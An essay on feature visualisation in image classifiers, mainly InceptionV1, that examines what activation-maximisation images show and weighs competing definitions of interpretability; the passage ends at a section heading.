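# What counts as an interpretation of a neural network, and what feature visualisation can show

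## What is feature visualisation, and what might it be taken to show?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly those that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and uses a computer to search for an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The resulting image, which often looks like something between a photograph and a repeating texture, is also called a feature visualisation. The technique belongs to interpretability research, the attempt to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people. Researchers treat the images as evidence of what the chosen part does, but exactly what they show is less obvious than it seems.

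### The network and its units

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The standard example in this field is InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network, which was entered in that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition as GoogLeNet, and both names are still used. It takes a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high and returns scores for 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network learned these distinctions from labelled photographs, without hand-written rules. During training, a computer runs the photographs through the network and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until the scores come out right.

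Much of the early research on the insides of neural networks was on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) traces mechanistic interpretability, the project of reverse-engineering a network from its internal parts, back to a series of studies of this network. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls it the early field's "model organism", the term biologists use for species such as the fruit fly.

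The network has 22 layers between the picture and the scores, counting only those with weights. Each layer calculates new numbers from those produced by the layer below. The smallest unit in a layer is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation for that picture. In this type of network, neurons are grouped into channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position of a grid laid over the picture, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. The layer that Szegedy and colleagues list as 4e has 832 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, giving 163,072 activations per picture. Later work calls this layer "mixed4e" and numbers its channels.

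A researcher may study a single neuron, a whole channel, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Here, "unit" means any of these. *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), gives a rough guide to what units respond to: edges or corners in the first layer, shapes and components such as a door or a leaf in the middle layers, and entire buildings or trees near the end.

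### Making an image, finding one, explaining one

The search behind a feature visualisation is called activation maximisation. It usually starts from random noise. The computer feeds the noise to the network, measures the unit's activation, and works out which small change to each pixel would raise that activation. One pixel might get a little brighter and another a little greener, as Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* describes. The computer makes these changes and repeats the process with the altered image. Most of the images in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) took 2,560 steps. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, the search changes only the image. Without further constraints, the result tends to look like static, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images.

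A simpler way to get an image that strongly activates a unit is to look for an existing one. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network and keeps those with the highest activations. *DORA* (2022) treats these natural examples and the synthetic images as two versions of one method. They serve much the same purpose, but have different weaknesses. Suppose that a unit's top photograph shows a bird on a branch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that such a photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. They add that the collection may lack the most informative images, and that the usual practice of inspecting the top nine can reveal just one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit.

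Olah and colleagues defend the synthetic image because it separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. If the branch contributes nothing, adding a branch to the image does not raise the activation, so nothing in the search favours adding one. In the same article, they grant that natural examples have the advantage of covering the whole range of activations, including weak and middling ones, whereas the search normally produces a single extreme case.

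Attribution, unlike feature visualisation, starts with a given picture and identifies which parts of it contributed to the network's output. Fast Company (2018) described a display, built by researchers at Google, that did this for a photograph of a Labrador and a kitten. It picked out the regions behind the network's two labels, including the dog's floppy ears and the cat's pointy ones. The best-known form of attribution is the saliency map, which shades the pixels of a photograph by how much they matter to the result. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* alongside synthetic images for whole categories. Saliency maps and feature visualisations are easy to confuse, but a saliency map concerns one photograph and may not hold for the next, while a feature visualisation concerns a unit and can be made without a photograph.

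### Where the method came from

In the 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such a cell an edge detector, and they call the images that make it fire strongly its preferred stimuli. Nguyen and colleagues present Hubel and Wiesel's experiment as the model for the later work on artificial networks.

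Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, brought the approach to deep networks and coined the term "activation maximization". The weights of a first-layer unit could already be displayed as a picture, but the methods for deeper layers were few and limited. Their networks were tiny by present standards and were trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern, and some of the third-layer patterns resembled digits. They claimed only that such a pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". When they used patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They also noted that studying units one at a time has limits, as does studying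 single neurons in the brain.

The method became known to the public in 2015, when Mordvintsev and colleagues turned noise into a picture of bananas by raising a network's "banana" output while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. When they did the same for dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had never received a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so that birds appeared in clouds. Google released the code as DeepDream, which Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) credits with starting a small art movement. The same post distinguishes DeepDream, which brings out whatever the network as a whole responds to, from later research on individual neurons.

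That research is the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, which came with visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet and did more than any other to set the method's present form. The basic search has changed little, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets it up almost exactly as the 2009 report did. According to the 2017 article, feature visualisation answers questions about what a network, or a part of one, is "looking for". A unit computes a weighted sum and does not literally look for anything, so the phrase must be shorthand. It could stand for several claims, some easier to support than others.

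### Four claims from one picture

Unit 143 is one of 512 channels in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues used a plain search to obtain an image for it, which contains eyes and downward-curving edges and looks like the tops of dogs' heads. Someone who sees the image might well say that the unit detects dogs' heads, and could mean any of the following.

1. This image activates the unit strongly (the activation claim).
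2. Natural images that contain dogs' heads activate the unit, and other natural images do not (the selectivity claim).
3. The unit stands for a concept that people can name, "dog's head" (the concept claim).
4. The network uses the unit's activity as a sign that a dog's head is present (the use claim).

The activation claim is easy to check by feeding the image to the network and reading off the activation. It is also almost guaranteed to be true, because the search selected the image for high activation. But it is just as true of images that nobody would accept as an interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues ran an unconstrained search on the "bell pepper" output of another classifier and got an image that the classifier labels a bell pepper but that a person can recognise nothing in. So if the dogs' heads tell us something about unit 143 that static would not, high activation cannot be the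 whole reason.

Testing the selectivity claim requires many photographs, including some without dogs. A single image at the extreme of the unit's range doesn't show what else activates the unit, or which things in the image matter. The obvious reading of unit 143, that it detects dogs' heads, turned out to be wrong. Olah and colleagues repeated the search with an extra term that forced several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The researchers revised their guess to fur texture, then checked it against natural examples, which broadly supported it. One of those examples was a spoon, close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit, which could not have been predicted from the original image. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* addresses a related gap by showing a unit's optimal stimulus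 alongside the directions in which that stimulus can change with little effect on the response.

The selectivity claim concerns how one unit responds to different images. Another test, also described as a test of selectivity, compares how different units respond to the same image. Erhan and colleagues fed the pattern they had found for each unit to the other units and found that most patterns were specific to their own unit. This is not always the case. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. A unit could pass either test while failing the other.

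Even if the photographs had all come out right, the concept claim would still need an argument, because a list of images that activate a unit does not come with a name. "Dog fur", "short brown fur" and "fine tan texture" all fit many photographs of dogs, but they differ on whether the unit should respond to the spoon. Some units are easier to name. Unit 9 in mixed5a responds to balls that look quite different from one another, and "ball" covers them. Unit 55 in mixed4e yields images of cats, foxes and car bodies. It became a standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated, though Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. Even a name fixed in advance can leave open what a unit responds to. The dumbbell output was named in the list of categories before anyone made an image of it, but the image also contained arms.

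Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a more general worry about names. Researchers developed the procedure by trial and error and kept the changes that made the images easier for people to recognise. A viewer's recognition of a dog is therefore weak evidence that the unit stands for one, since researchers would have changed the procedure if viewers had recognised nothing. I think this worry can be overstated.

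The objection counts against naming a unit from its image alone, but less so against the treatment of unit 143, where the guess came from the image and the photographs could have refuted it.

The use claim is about how later layers use the unit's output. A unit might respond only to dog fur while later layers give its output almost no weight, or count it towards "sofa". No collection of activating images, synthetic or natural, can rule this out, because such images only show what activates the unit. Evidence for the use claim requires tracing the unit's connections to later layers or intervening on the network, for instance by silencing the unit and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs.

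OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports a simpler intervention. Maps built from feature visualisations suggested that a classifier treated noodles as a sign of a wok rather than a frying pan. Adding noodles to the corner of an image tested this hypothesis, and it fooled the classifier 45% of the time. The test shows that noodles affect the classifier's answer, but the use claim also requires a specific unit through which they do so, and the test does not identify one.

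Accounts of use also tend to depend on the weaker claims. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) distinguishes methods that characterise what a unit represents from mechanistic accounts, which explain how a network computes complex features from simpler ones. It observes that mechanistic accounts commonly illustrate the simpler features with strongly activating images. If "dog's head" is the wrong name for unit 143, an account of how later layers combine dogs' heads with other things repeats the mistake.

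How much of this a researcher needs depends partly on their purpose. An image and a few photographs can help a lot with a first guess about an unfamiliar unit, but explaining why a classifier mislabels woks takes more evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. This leaves open what it does give, and which of these claims must hold before the image counts as an interpretation of the network.

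## What do people mean by interpretability?

The four claims about unit 143 differ in strength, and which of them an interpretation has to support depends on what an interpretation is. Machine learning researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers regularly described models as interpretable without defining the word. He reviewed the literature and concluded that it was ill-defined and that people used it for several distinct ideas. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions that make a model interpretable to a given person as an open question. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) cites Murphy's (2023) claim that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will, but proposes a general definition.

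Some definitions of interpretability describe a model, while others describe something a researcher produces about a model, such as a picture. Several only make sense relative to a particular person, so a model could be interpretable to an engineer but not to a patient.

### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Lipton divides the ideas he found into two groups. Transparency is about how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability is about what else people can learn from a trained model, often without finding out how it works.

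Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to the procedure that trained it. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branching point in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

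InceptionV1 is far from simulatable because of its size, not because it is a neural network. Someone who calculated one activation per second would need 45 hours for the layer mixed4e alone. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton puts visualisation under post-hoc interpretability, with the *Inceptionism* images of 2015 as an example. On this classification, people can learn something about a network from a feature visualisation without the network becoming transparent. He adds that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc methods are used to find out what individual parameters signify, an aim he groups under transparency. Visualising hidden units (those between the input and the output) looks like such a method. If every unit had an image that correctly explained it, the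 network would be much closer to decomposable, although nobody could simulate it.

Lipton says researchers who propose a post-hoc method should state a clear objective and show that the method achieves it. He also warns that a method optimised to satisfy subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading explanations. That warning applies to feature visualisation because its developers kept the changes that made the images easier to recognise.

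### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a model affects someone's health or liberty, people should use one that is interpretable by design rather than rely on post-hoc explanations. For Rudin, this usually means a model with constraints on its form. For example, it might use only a few variables, or its output might only ever rise as a certain variable rises. She holds that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because a constraint that helps in one field may be useless in another.

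Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested after release. It requires more than 130 factors. She reports that a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes is equally accurate, and a judge can read all of it.

The argument against explaining a black box is that any explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it matches the model's computation completely, in which case it would be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which tenth.

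Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model built to reproduce the first one's predictions. A feature visualisation makes no predictions on its own, so her argument does not carry over directly. Her discussion of saliency maps is more relevant. She shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map shows which part of the photograph matters, but not what the network does with it. A feature visualisation is incomplete in other ways. For instance, it shows only the extreme of a unit's range.

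Rudin advises building a different model. This is sensible for a court, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what a unit in an existing network does. She also grants that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. But she thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

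### From a concept to a picture

The definition most favourable to feature visualisation comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as the "mapping of an abstract concept", such as a category that a network predicts, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and text are such domains because people can look at them or read them, but lists of numbers with no documented meaning are not. The paper reserves "explanation" for the collection of features in a single example that contributed to the network's decision. A heatmap over a photograph is therefore an explanation, and a feature visualisation is an interpretation.

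They present activation maximisation as a way to build what they call a prototype of a category. Write $x$ for an image, $\omega_c$ for the category and $p(\omega_c \mid x)$ for the probability that the network assigns to the category when given the image. The prototype is the image that solves

$$\max_{x}\; \log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is higher for images that the network confidently places in the category. The second penalises large pixel values, with weight $\lambda$. For photographs, the penalty produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour.

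This procedure meets the definition almost automatically, because it turns an abstract category into an image people can look at. But the unrecognisable "bell pepper" image that Nguyen and colleagues produced also meets it, unless the definition requires people to make sense of the particular result as well as the domain it belongs to. Montavon and colleagues do say that a prototype should be representative of the concept as well as interpretable, which is a substantial further requirement. They point out that a single prototype cannot fully represent a category that contains several distinct kinds of image.

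Another difficulty is that the definition assumes the concept is already known. This makes sense for the output neurons that Montavon and colleagues discuss, since each stands for a named category. But for a hidden unit such as unit 143, nobody knows in advance which concept, if any, the image is supposed to express. Researchers usually make the image to find out.

Montavon and colleagues claim only that the method gives a functional understanding of the model. By this they mean a description of its behaviour from outside, and they explicitly set aside its inner workings and internal representations. So a feature visualisation can count as an interpretation under their definition and still show nothing about how the network computes its answer.

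### What a person can do with an interpretation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This is close to the dictionary definition, and it does not by itself provide a way to tell whether a method has succeeded. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that researchers relied largely on knowing interpretability when they saw it. Their main contribution is a classification of tests of interpretability.

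An application-grounded test uses real people and a real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to try to diagnose the disease, and the researcher compares their performance with how well they do when a person supplies the explanation. Such experiments are expensive. A human-grounded test replaces the task with a simpler one that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in an input to alter the model's output. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A functionally-grounded test measures a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of variables a model uses, without involving people. It is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in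 is a good one.

Two human-grounded tests could easily produce opposite results for feature visualisations. In one, people choose the better of two images, and they may well prefer the one that looks more like a photograph. In the other, forward simulation, they see the image and then predict which new photographs activate the unit. An attractive, recognisable image can still lead to bad predictions. Researchers have since run prediction experiments on feature visualisations.

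Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) express the idea of prediction mathematically in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They compare two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the input is translated into terms the user understands, and the user predicts the answer with a mental model. In the second, the machine calculates the answer, which is then translated into the user's terms. If both routes give the same answer for every input, the machine has a property they call inference equivariance.

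The spoon that activated unit 143 shows how the property can fail. A user who believes that the unit detects dog fur will predict a weak response when told that the input is a spoon, but the unit actually responds strongly.

Checking every input is infeasible, since even black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, more than 10³⁰. For this reason among others, Barbiero and colleagues consider successful prediction necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and add further conditions. The model should keep only the information it needs for its task and have a form the user can reason about, so a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model. Its variables should also mean what the user's words mean.

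This last condition depends on an exact definition of a concept. A set of descriptions and a set of objects form a concept if the objects are exactly those that satisfy all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that all the objects satisfy. A translation is sound if it changes the words but keeps the objects, as when "black" becomes "noir". Likewise, "dog fur" is a sound name for a unit only if the unit picks out exactly the things the words apply to. Few units are likely to meet such a strict standard, but it makes clear what a sound name requires.

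Barbiero and colleagues rule out what they call traditional feature attribution, in which they include Erhan and colleagues' 2009 report on activation maximisation. That classification is odd, since activation maximisation doesn't explain the response to any given input. But their objection still applies, because they object that these methods work in the original input space and do not guarantee a smaller set of variables containing all and only the information relevant to the output. A feature visualisation is a full-size image with no indication of which of its properties matter.

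### Accurate about the model, or about the world?

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, have a different purpose. They want to use models to learn about whatever the data describe, such as genes or patients, and they judge an interpretation by three standards.

Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. This is different from forward simulation, in which a person tries to predict what the model will do. Descriptive accuracy is how correctly an interpretation method describes what the model has learned from the data, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need something different from the same model.

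One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. The model's form let them inspect the effect of each variable separately, and they discovered that it associated asthma with a lower risk. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma in the data had received aggressive care, and more of them had survived as a result. The interpretation was useful because it accurately described the model's mistake, which was to lower its estimate for patients with asthma. It would have been false and dangerous to conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia.

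Murdoch and colleagues classify images that maximise activation as a post-hoc method. Their example is a study in which researchers showed pictures to macaque monkeys while recording from cells in V4, an area of the visual system. The researchers trained neural networks to predict each cell's response, then used activation maximisation to make an image with a high predicted response. All three standards matter here, because the network has to predict the cell's responses well, the image has to describe the network, and neuroscientists have to learn something from the result.

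The researchers worried that the image might depend on their choice of network, so they fitted eighteen models and searched for one image across all of them. Murdoch and colleagues say a visualisation must be stable in this way before we can trust it, because one that changes with the choice of model probably isn't meaningful. That is right when the aim is to understand the cell. It doesn't hold in the same way when the aim is to understand InceptionV1 itself, because another network might really have different units. For InceptionV1, an image that changed with the random starting noise would be more worrying, although Olah and colleagues' varied images of unit 143 show that differences between images can also be informative.

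### What makes an interpretation mechanistic

Much of the research that followed from feature visualisation is called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense describes research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, which are functions that turn some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. People also use the word for any work from a particular research community, many of whose members took up the subject because they were worried about the dangers of AI. Lately it has become a label for interpretability research in general.

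According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, the lead author of the 2017 article on feature visualisation, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to separate the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted. A circuit is a set of connected units and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation.

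A feature visualisation describes part of a model's internals, so it is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. The narrow sense excludes research that only correlates activations with particular inputs, such as collecting the photographs that most activate a unit. A synthetic image is harder to classify because the search that produces it changes pixels and measures the effect on the unit, which provides causal evidence of a sort. But the image doesn't describe the calculation that leads from the pixels to the unit, and it contains no information about what happens after the unit. I would count it as evidence towards a mechanistic account, but not as a mechanistic account itself.

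Some researchers have proposed stricter definitions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist, in this case inside the network. A causal-mechanistic explanation has to cover the process from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a similar end-to-end requirement would exclude most early mechanistic research, and that few researchers have adopted it.

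*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a formal definition of an interpretation that allows for approximation. It defines a circuit as a graph of variables and functions that reproduces a network's output on some task. An interpretation of the circuit is another causal model, typically simpler, whose variables correspond to the circuit's in a way that preserves the causal relationships. The interpretation is η-faithful if its output matches the circuit's with an error of at most η across the task's inputs.

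This definition partly answers Rudin. She assumes that an explanation must either equal the model or misrepresent it, whereas Sun and Toneva allow a description that omits detail but gets the causal structure right. Someone who groups the variables differently gets a different interpretation of the same circuit, and both interpretations can be faithful.

### How the definitions come apart

A faithful account may be impossible to follow. Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit has what they call a trivial interpretation, the circuit itself, which has zero error but is "not very useful". For InceptionV1, this would be the complete list of weights, with instructions for the arithmetic. It would fail Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because it isn't in terms that a person can understand.

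The opposite failure is an account that is clear but false. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, without using race. In her datasets, both variables are correlated with race. Someone could therefore build a second model that does use race, find that it reproduces most of the original's predictions, and conclude that the original predicts a person's arrest because that person is black. Any judge would understand this explanation, and it might even help the judge guess the model's output, but it is a false description of the computation. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

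Someone can predict a network's outputs perfectly without knowing how it works. Sun and Toneva built 600 networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks use six procedures, with 100 variants of each, and all are at least 96% accurate. Some sort the list and compare the result with the correct sequence, while others count and look for duplicates. Someone who believed that a counting network sorts would still predict its correct answers, but would be wrong about every intermediate step. Sun and Toneva also measured how similar the networks' internal activity was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 among the different sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

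The same thing could happen with a feature visualisation. The image might help people predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs because it contains something that usually accompanies the real cause of the response. The predictions would fail only on unusual photographs, so an experiment without any would not detect the error.

### Useful for what?

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that not every system needs interpretation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code can do without it, because people have studied the problem well and mistakes have minor consequences. They argue that the need arises when a task has an aim, such as safety or fairness, that nobody has fully formalised.

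Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its results by what they enable people to do. They call research actionable if its insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, and they count as an action only a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. The discovery that noodles make a classifier more likely to see a wok is an insight in this sense. Changing the training photographs because of it would be an action. (Barbiero and colleagues also use the word "actionable", but they apply it to definitions that researchers can test and use in designing models.)

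Orgad and colleagues assess research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests whether the action works. A closing remark that a result "could inform safety research" scores low on both. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also expect a method to do better than standard alternatives. For feature visualisation, an obvious alternative is natural examples, which take much less effort to interpret if one already has the photographs.

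They value exploratory work and do not think that every study must lead to an action. But they claim that acting on a finding provides evidence that it reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. It does provide some evidence, but a decision can turn out well even when the account behind it is wrong. Murdoch and colleagues accept that an interpretation of limited accuracy may still be useful, and recommend checking it against something external, such as another experiment. Philosophers of science have a related dispute about whether understanding requires truth.

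### Five requirements

These definitions contain five distinct requirements. The first is faithfulness, which corresponds to Murdoch and colleagues' descriptive accuracy and is the main concern of Rudin's criticism. The second is that an interpretation can be named, which comes from the idea in Montavon and colleagues and in Barbiero and colleagues that it should connect the model to a human concept. The third is that a person can predict the model's output, as in Lipton's simulatability and Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation. The fourth, from the narrow sense of "mechanistic", is evidence about how the network uses the unit. The fifth is usefulness, the standard behind application-grounded tests and actionability.

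An image by itself can't be true or false in the way a sentence can. Most of the requirements therefore apply to what people produce using the image, such as a description, a name or a guess.

| Requirement | Object of the judgement | Test | What a feature visualisation would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The description of the unit that a researcher reads off the image | Compare the description with the unit's activations on many inputs, including some chosen to refute it | Lead to a description that holds beyond the optimised image and does not depend on accidents of the search |
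| Nameable | A label for the unit | Check whether the inputs that fit the label are the ones that activate the unit | Suggest a label that is neither too broad nor too narrow |
| Predictive | The guesses of a person who has seen the image | Ask for the unit's response to new inputs, and compare the guesses with those of people who saw natural examples or nothing | Make the guesses more accurate |
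| Shows use in the network | A claim about the unit's effect on later layers and on the output | Trace the unit's connections, or change its activation and measure what follows | Suggest an effect that the tracing or the intervention then confirms |
| Useful | A decision that someone makes because of the image | Compare the outcome with what people achieve without the image or with a simpler method | Lead to a better decision than the alternatives do |

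## How is a feature visualisation made, and how much of it comes from the method?

A description based on a feature visualisation is faithful only if it describes the unit rather than the search that produced the image. The search has several settings, and most of them leave visible traces in the image, some of them deliberate. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) makes feature visualisations for a network that processes pictures of patients' neurons, and its search includes a small penalty on pixel values "to promote dark backgrounds". A viewer who concluded from these images that the units respond to dark backgrounds would be mistaking an effect of the penalty for a property of the units.

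### The objective and the search

Write $x$ for an image and $a(x)$ for the unit's activation when the network receives that image. Most methods look for the image that solves

$$\max_{x}\; a(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

$R(x)$ is a number that gets larger as the image looks less natural by some chosen measure, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this counts against activation. Montavon and colleagues' prototype of a category has this form, with the squared size of the pixel values as $R$. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is hard to find a measure that perfectly matches the structure of natural images, so researchers use stand-ins.

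The search itself is short:

1. Start from an image, usually random noise.
2. Run it through the network, with the weights fixed, and calculate $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast this number would rise if the value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out the weight adjustments during training, supplies the whole gradient in one backward pass.
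4. Move every pixel value a little way along its gradient: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

For a deep network, the objective has many separate peaks, so the result can depend on the starting image. It also depends on when the researcher stops. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses 1,000 steps, and Fel and colleagues use 256. Even the 2,560 steps of *Feature Visualization* did not reach a peak, and much longer runs kept improving the objective. A published image is therefore the point the search had reached when it stopped, which is rarely the input that activates the unit most.

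### What to maximise

The activation $a(x)$ can be that of a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer. For a neuron, the search produces a pattern around one position in the image. For a channel, it maximises the sum of the activations at all positions, so an image scores higher if it repeats the pattern wherever it fits. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses channels, which probably explains some of the tiled look of its images. For a layer, the search maximises the sum of the squared activations, as in DeepDream.

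The target can also be a direction. *Feature Visualization* reports that adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did. The search can also minimise the target's value. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows this for neuron 484 in layer mixed4d of InceptionV1, using its value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Wheels raise that value, and something that seems to have eyes, with no obvious link to wheels, lowers it.

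An output category presents a choice between the raw score $z_c$, known as the logit, and the probability that the network calculates from all the scores:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The search can raise the probability of category $c$ by lowering the scores of other categories, without adding anything that belongs to $c$. This is the usual explanation for why optimising logits gives better-looking images, although *Feature Visualization* also considers the possibility that the probability is just harder to optimise.

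The choice of target can greatly affect what a feature visualisation shows. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, picked the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision and made an image that maximised their summed activation. They then measured whether the image preserved the features behind the decision. For a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and combines information across all of them, top-1 accuracy on this test was 0.11 with the network's own neurons as targets. It rose to 0.99 with targets from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first one's activity using only a few features at a time. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network like InceptionV1, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.83. An unrevealing image may therefore mean only that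 the researcher chose the wrong target.

Researchers who want several images of one unit can add a diversity term. The version in *Feature Visualization* records, for each image, how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i\, a_j.$$

It then penalises similarity between the tables $G$ of different images, which pushes their textures apart. This changed the guess about unit 143 from dogs' heads to fur. But the article warns that the pressure to differ can bring in unrelated things, such as eyes. An image without eyes that still activates the unit strongly shows that eyes are not necessary, but eyes in one image of the set are weaker evidence that the unit responds to them, because they may be there only to make that image different from the others.

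### Why the plain search ends in noise

With $\lambda = 0$ and no other constraint, the search produces fine speckle that activates the unit strongly. One reason is that a colour picture for InceptionV1 consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost no combination of them looks like a photograph. With so many numbers, changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in activation. Another reason is that many layers shrink the grid by skipping positions or keeping one value from each block, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* regards this pattern as an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

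The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier misclassifies them. Both come from following the gradient with respect to the pixels. As *Learned Features* explains, an adversarial search starts from a photograph and raises the score of an incorrect category, while a feature visualisation usually starts from noise. The procedures are similar enough that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses activation maximisation to make adversarial examples. Fel and colleagues note that speckle is less common in networks that resist adversarial examples, which suggests that it depends on the network as well as the search.

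The unit does respond to this noise, so the noise is a valid example of "what the unit computes" if that phrase covers every possible input. *Feature Visualization* treats such images as a kind of cheating because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. That is a judgement about which inputs matter, and researchers apply it when they use an image prior.

### Penalties, jitter and Fourier space

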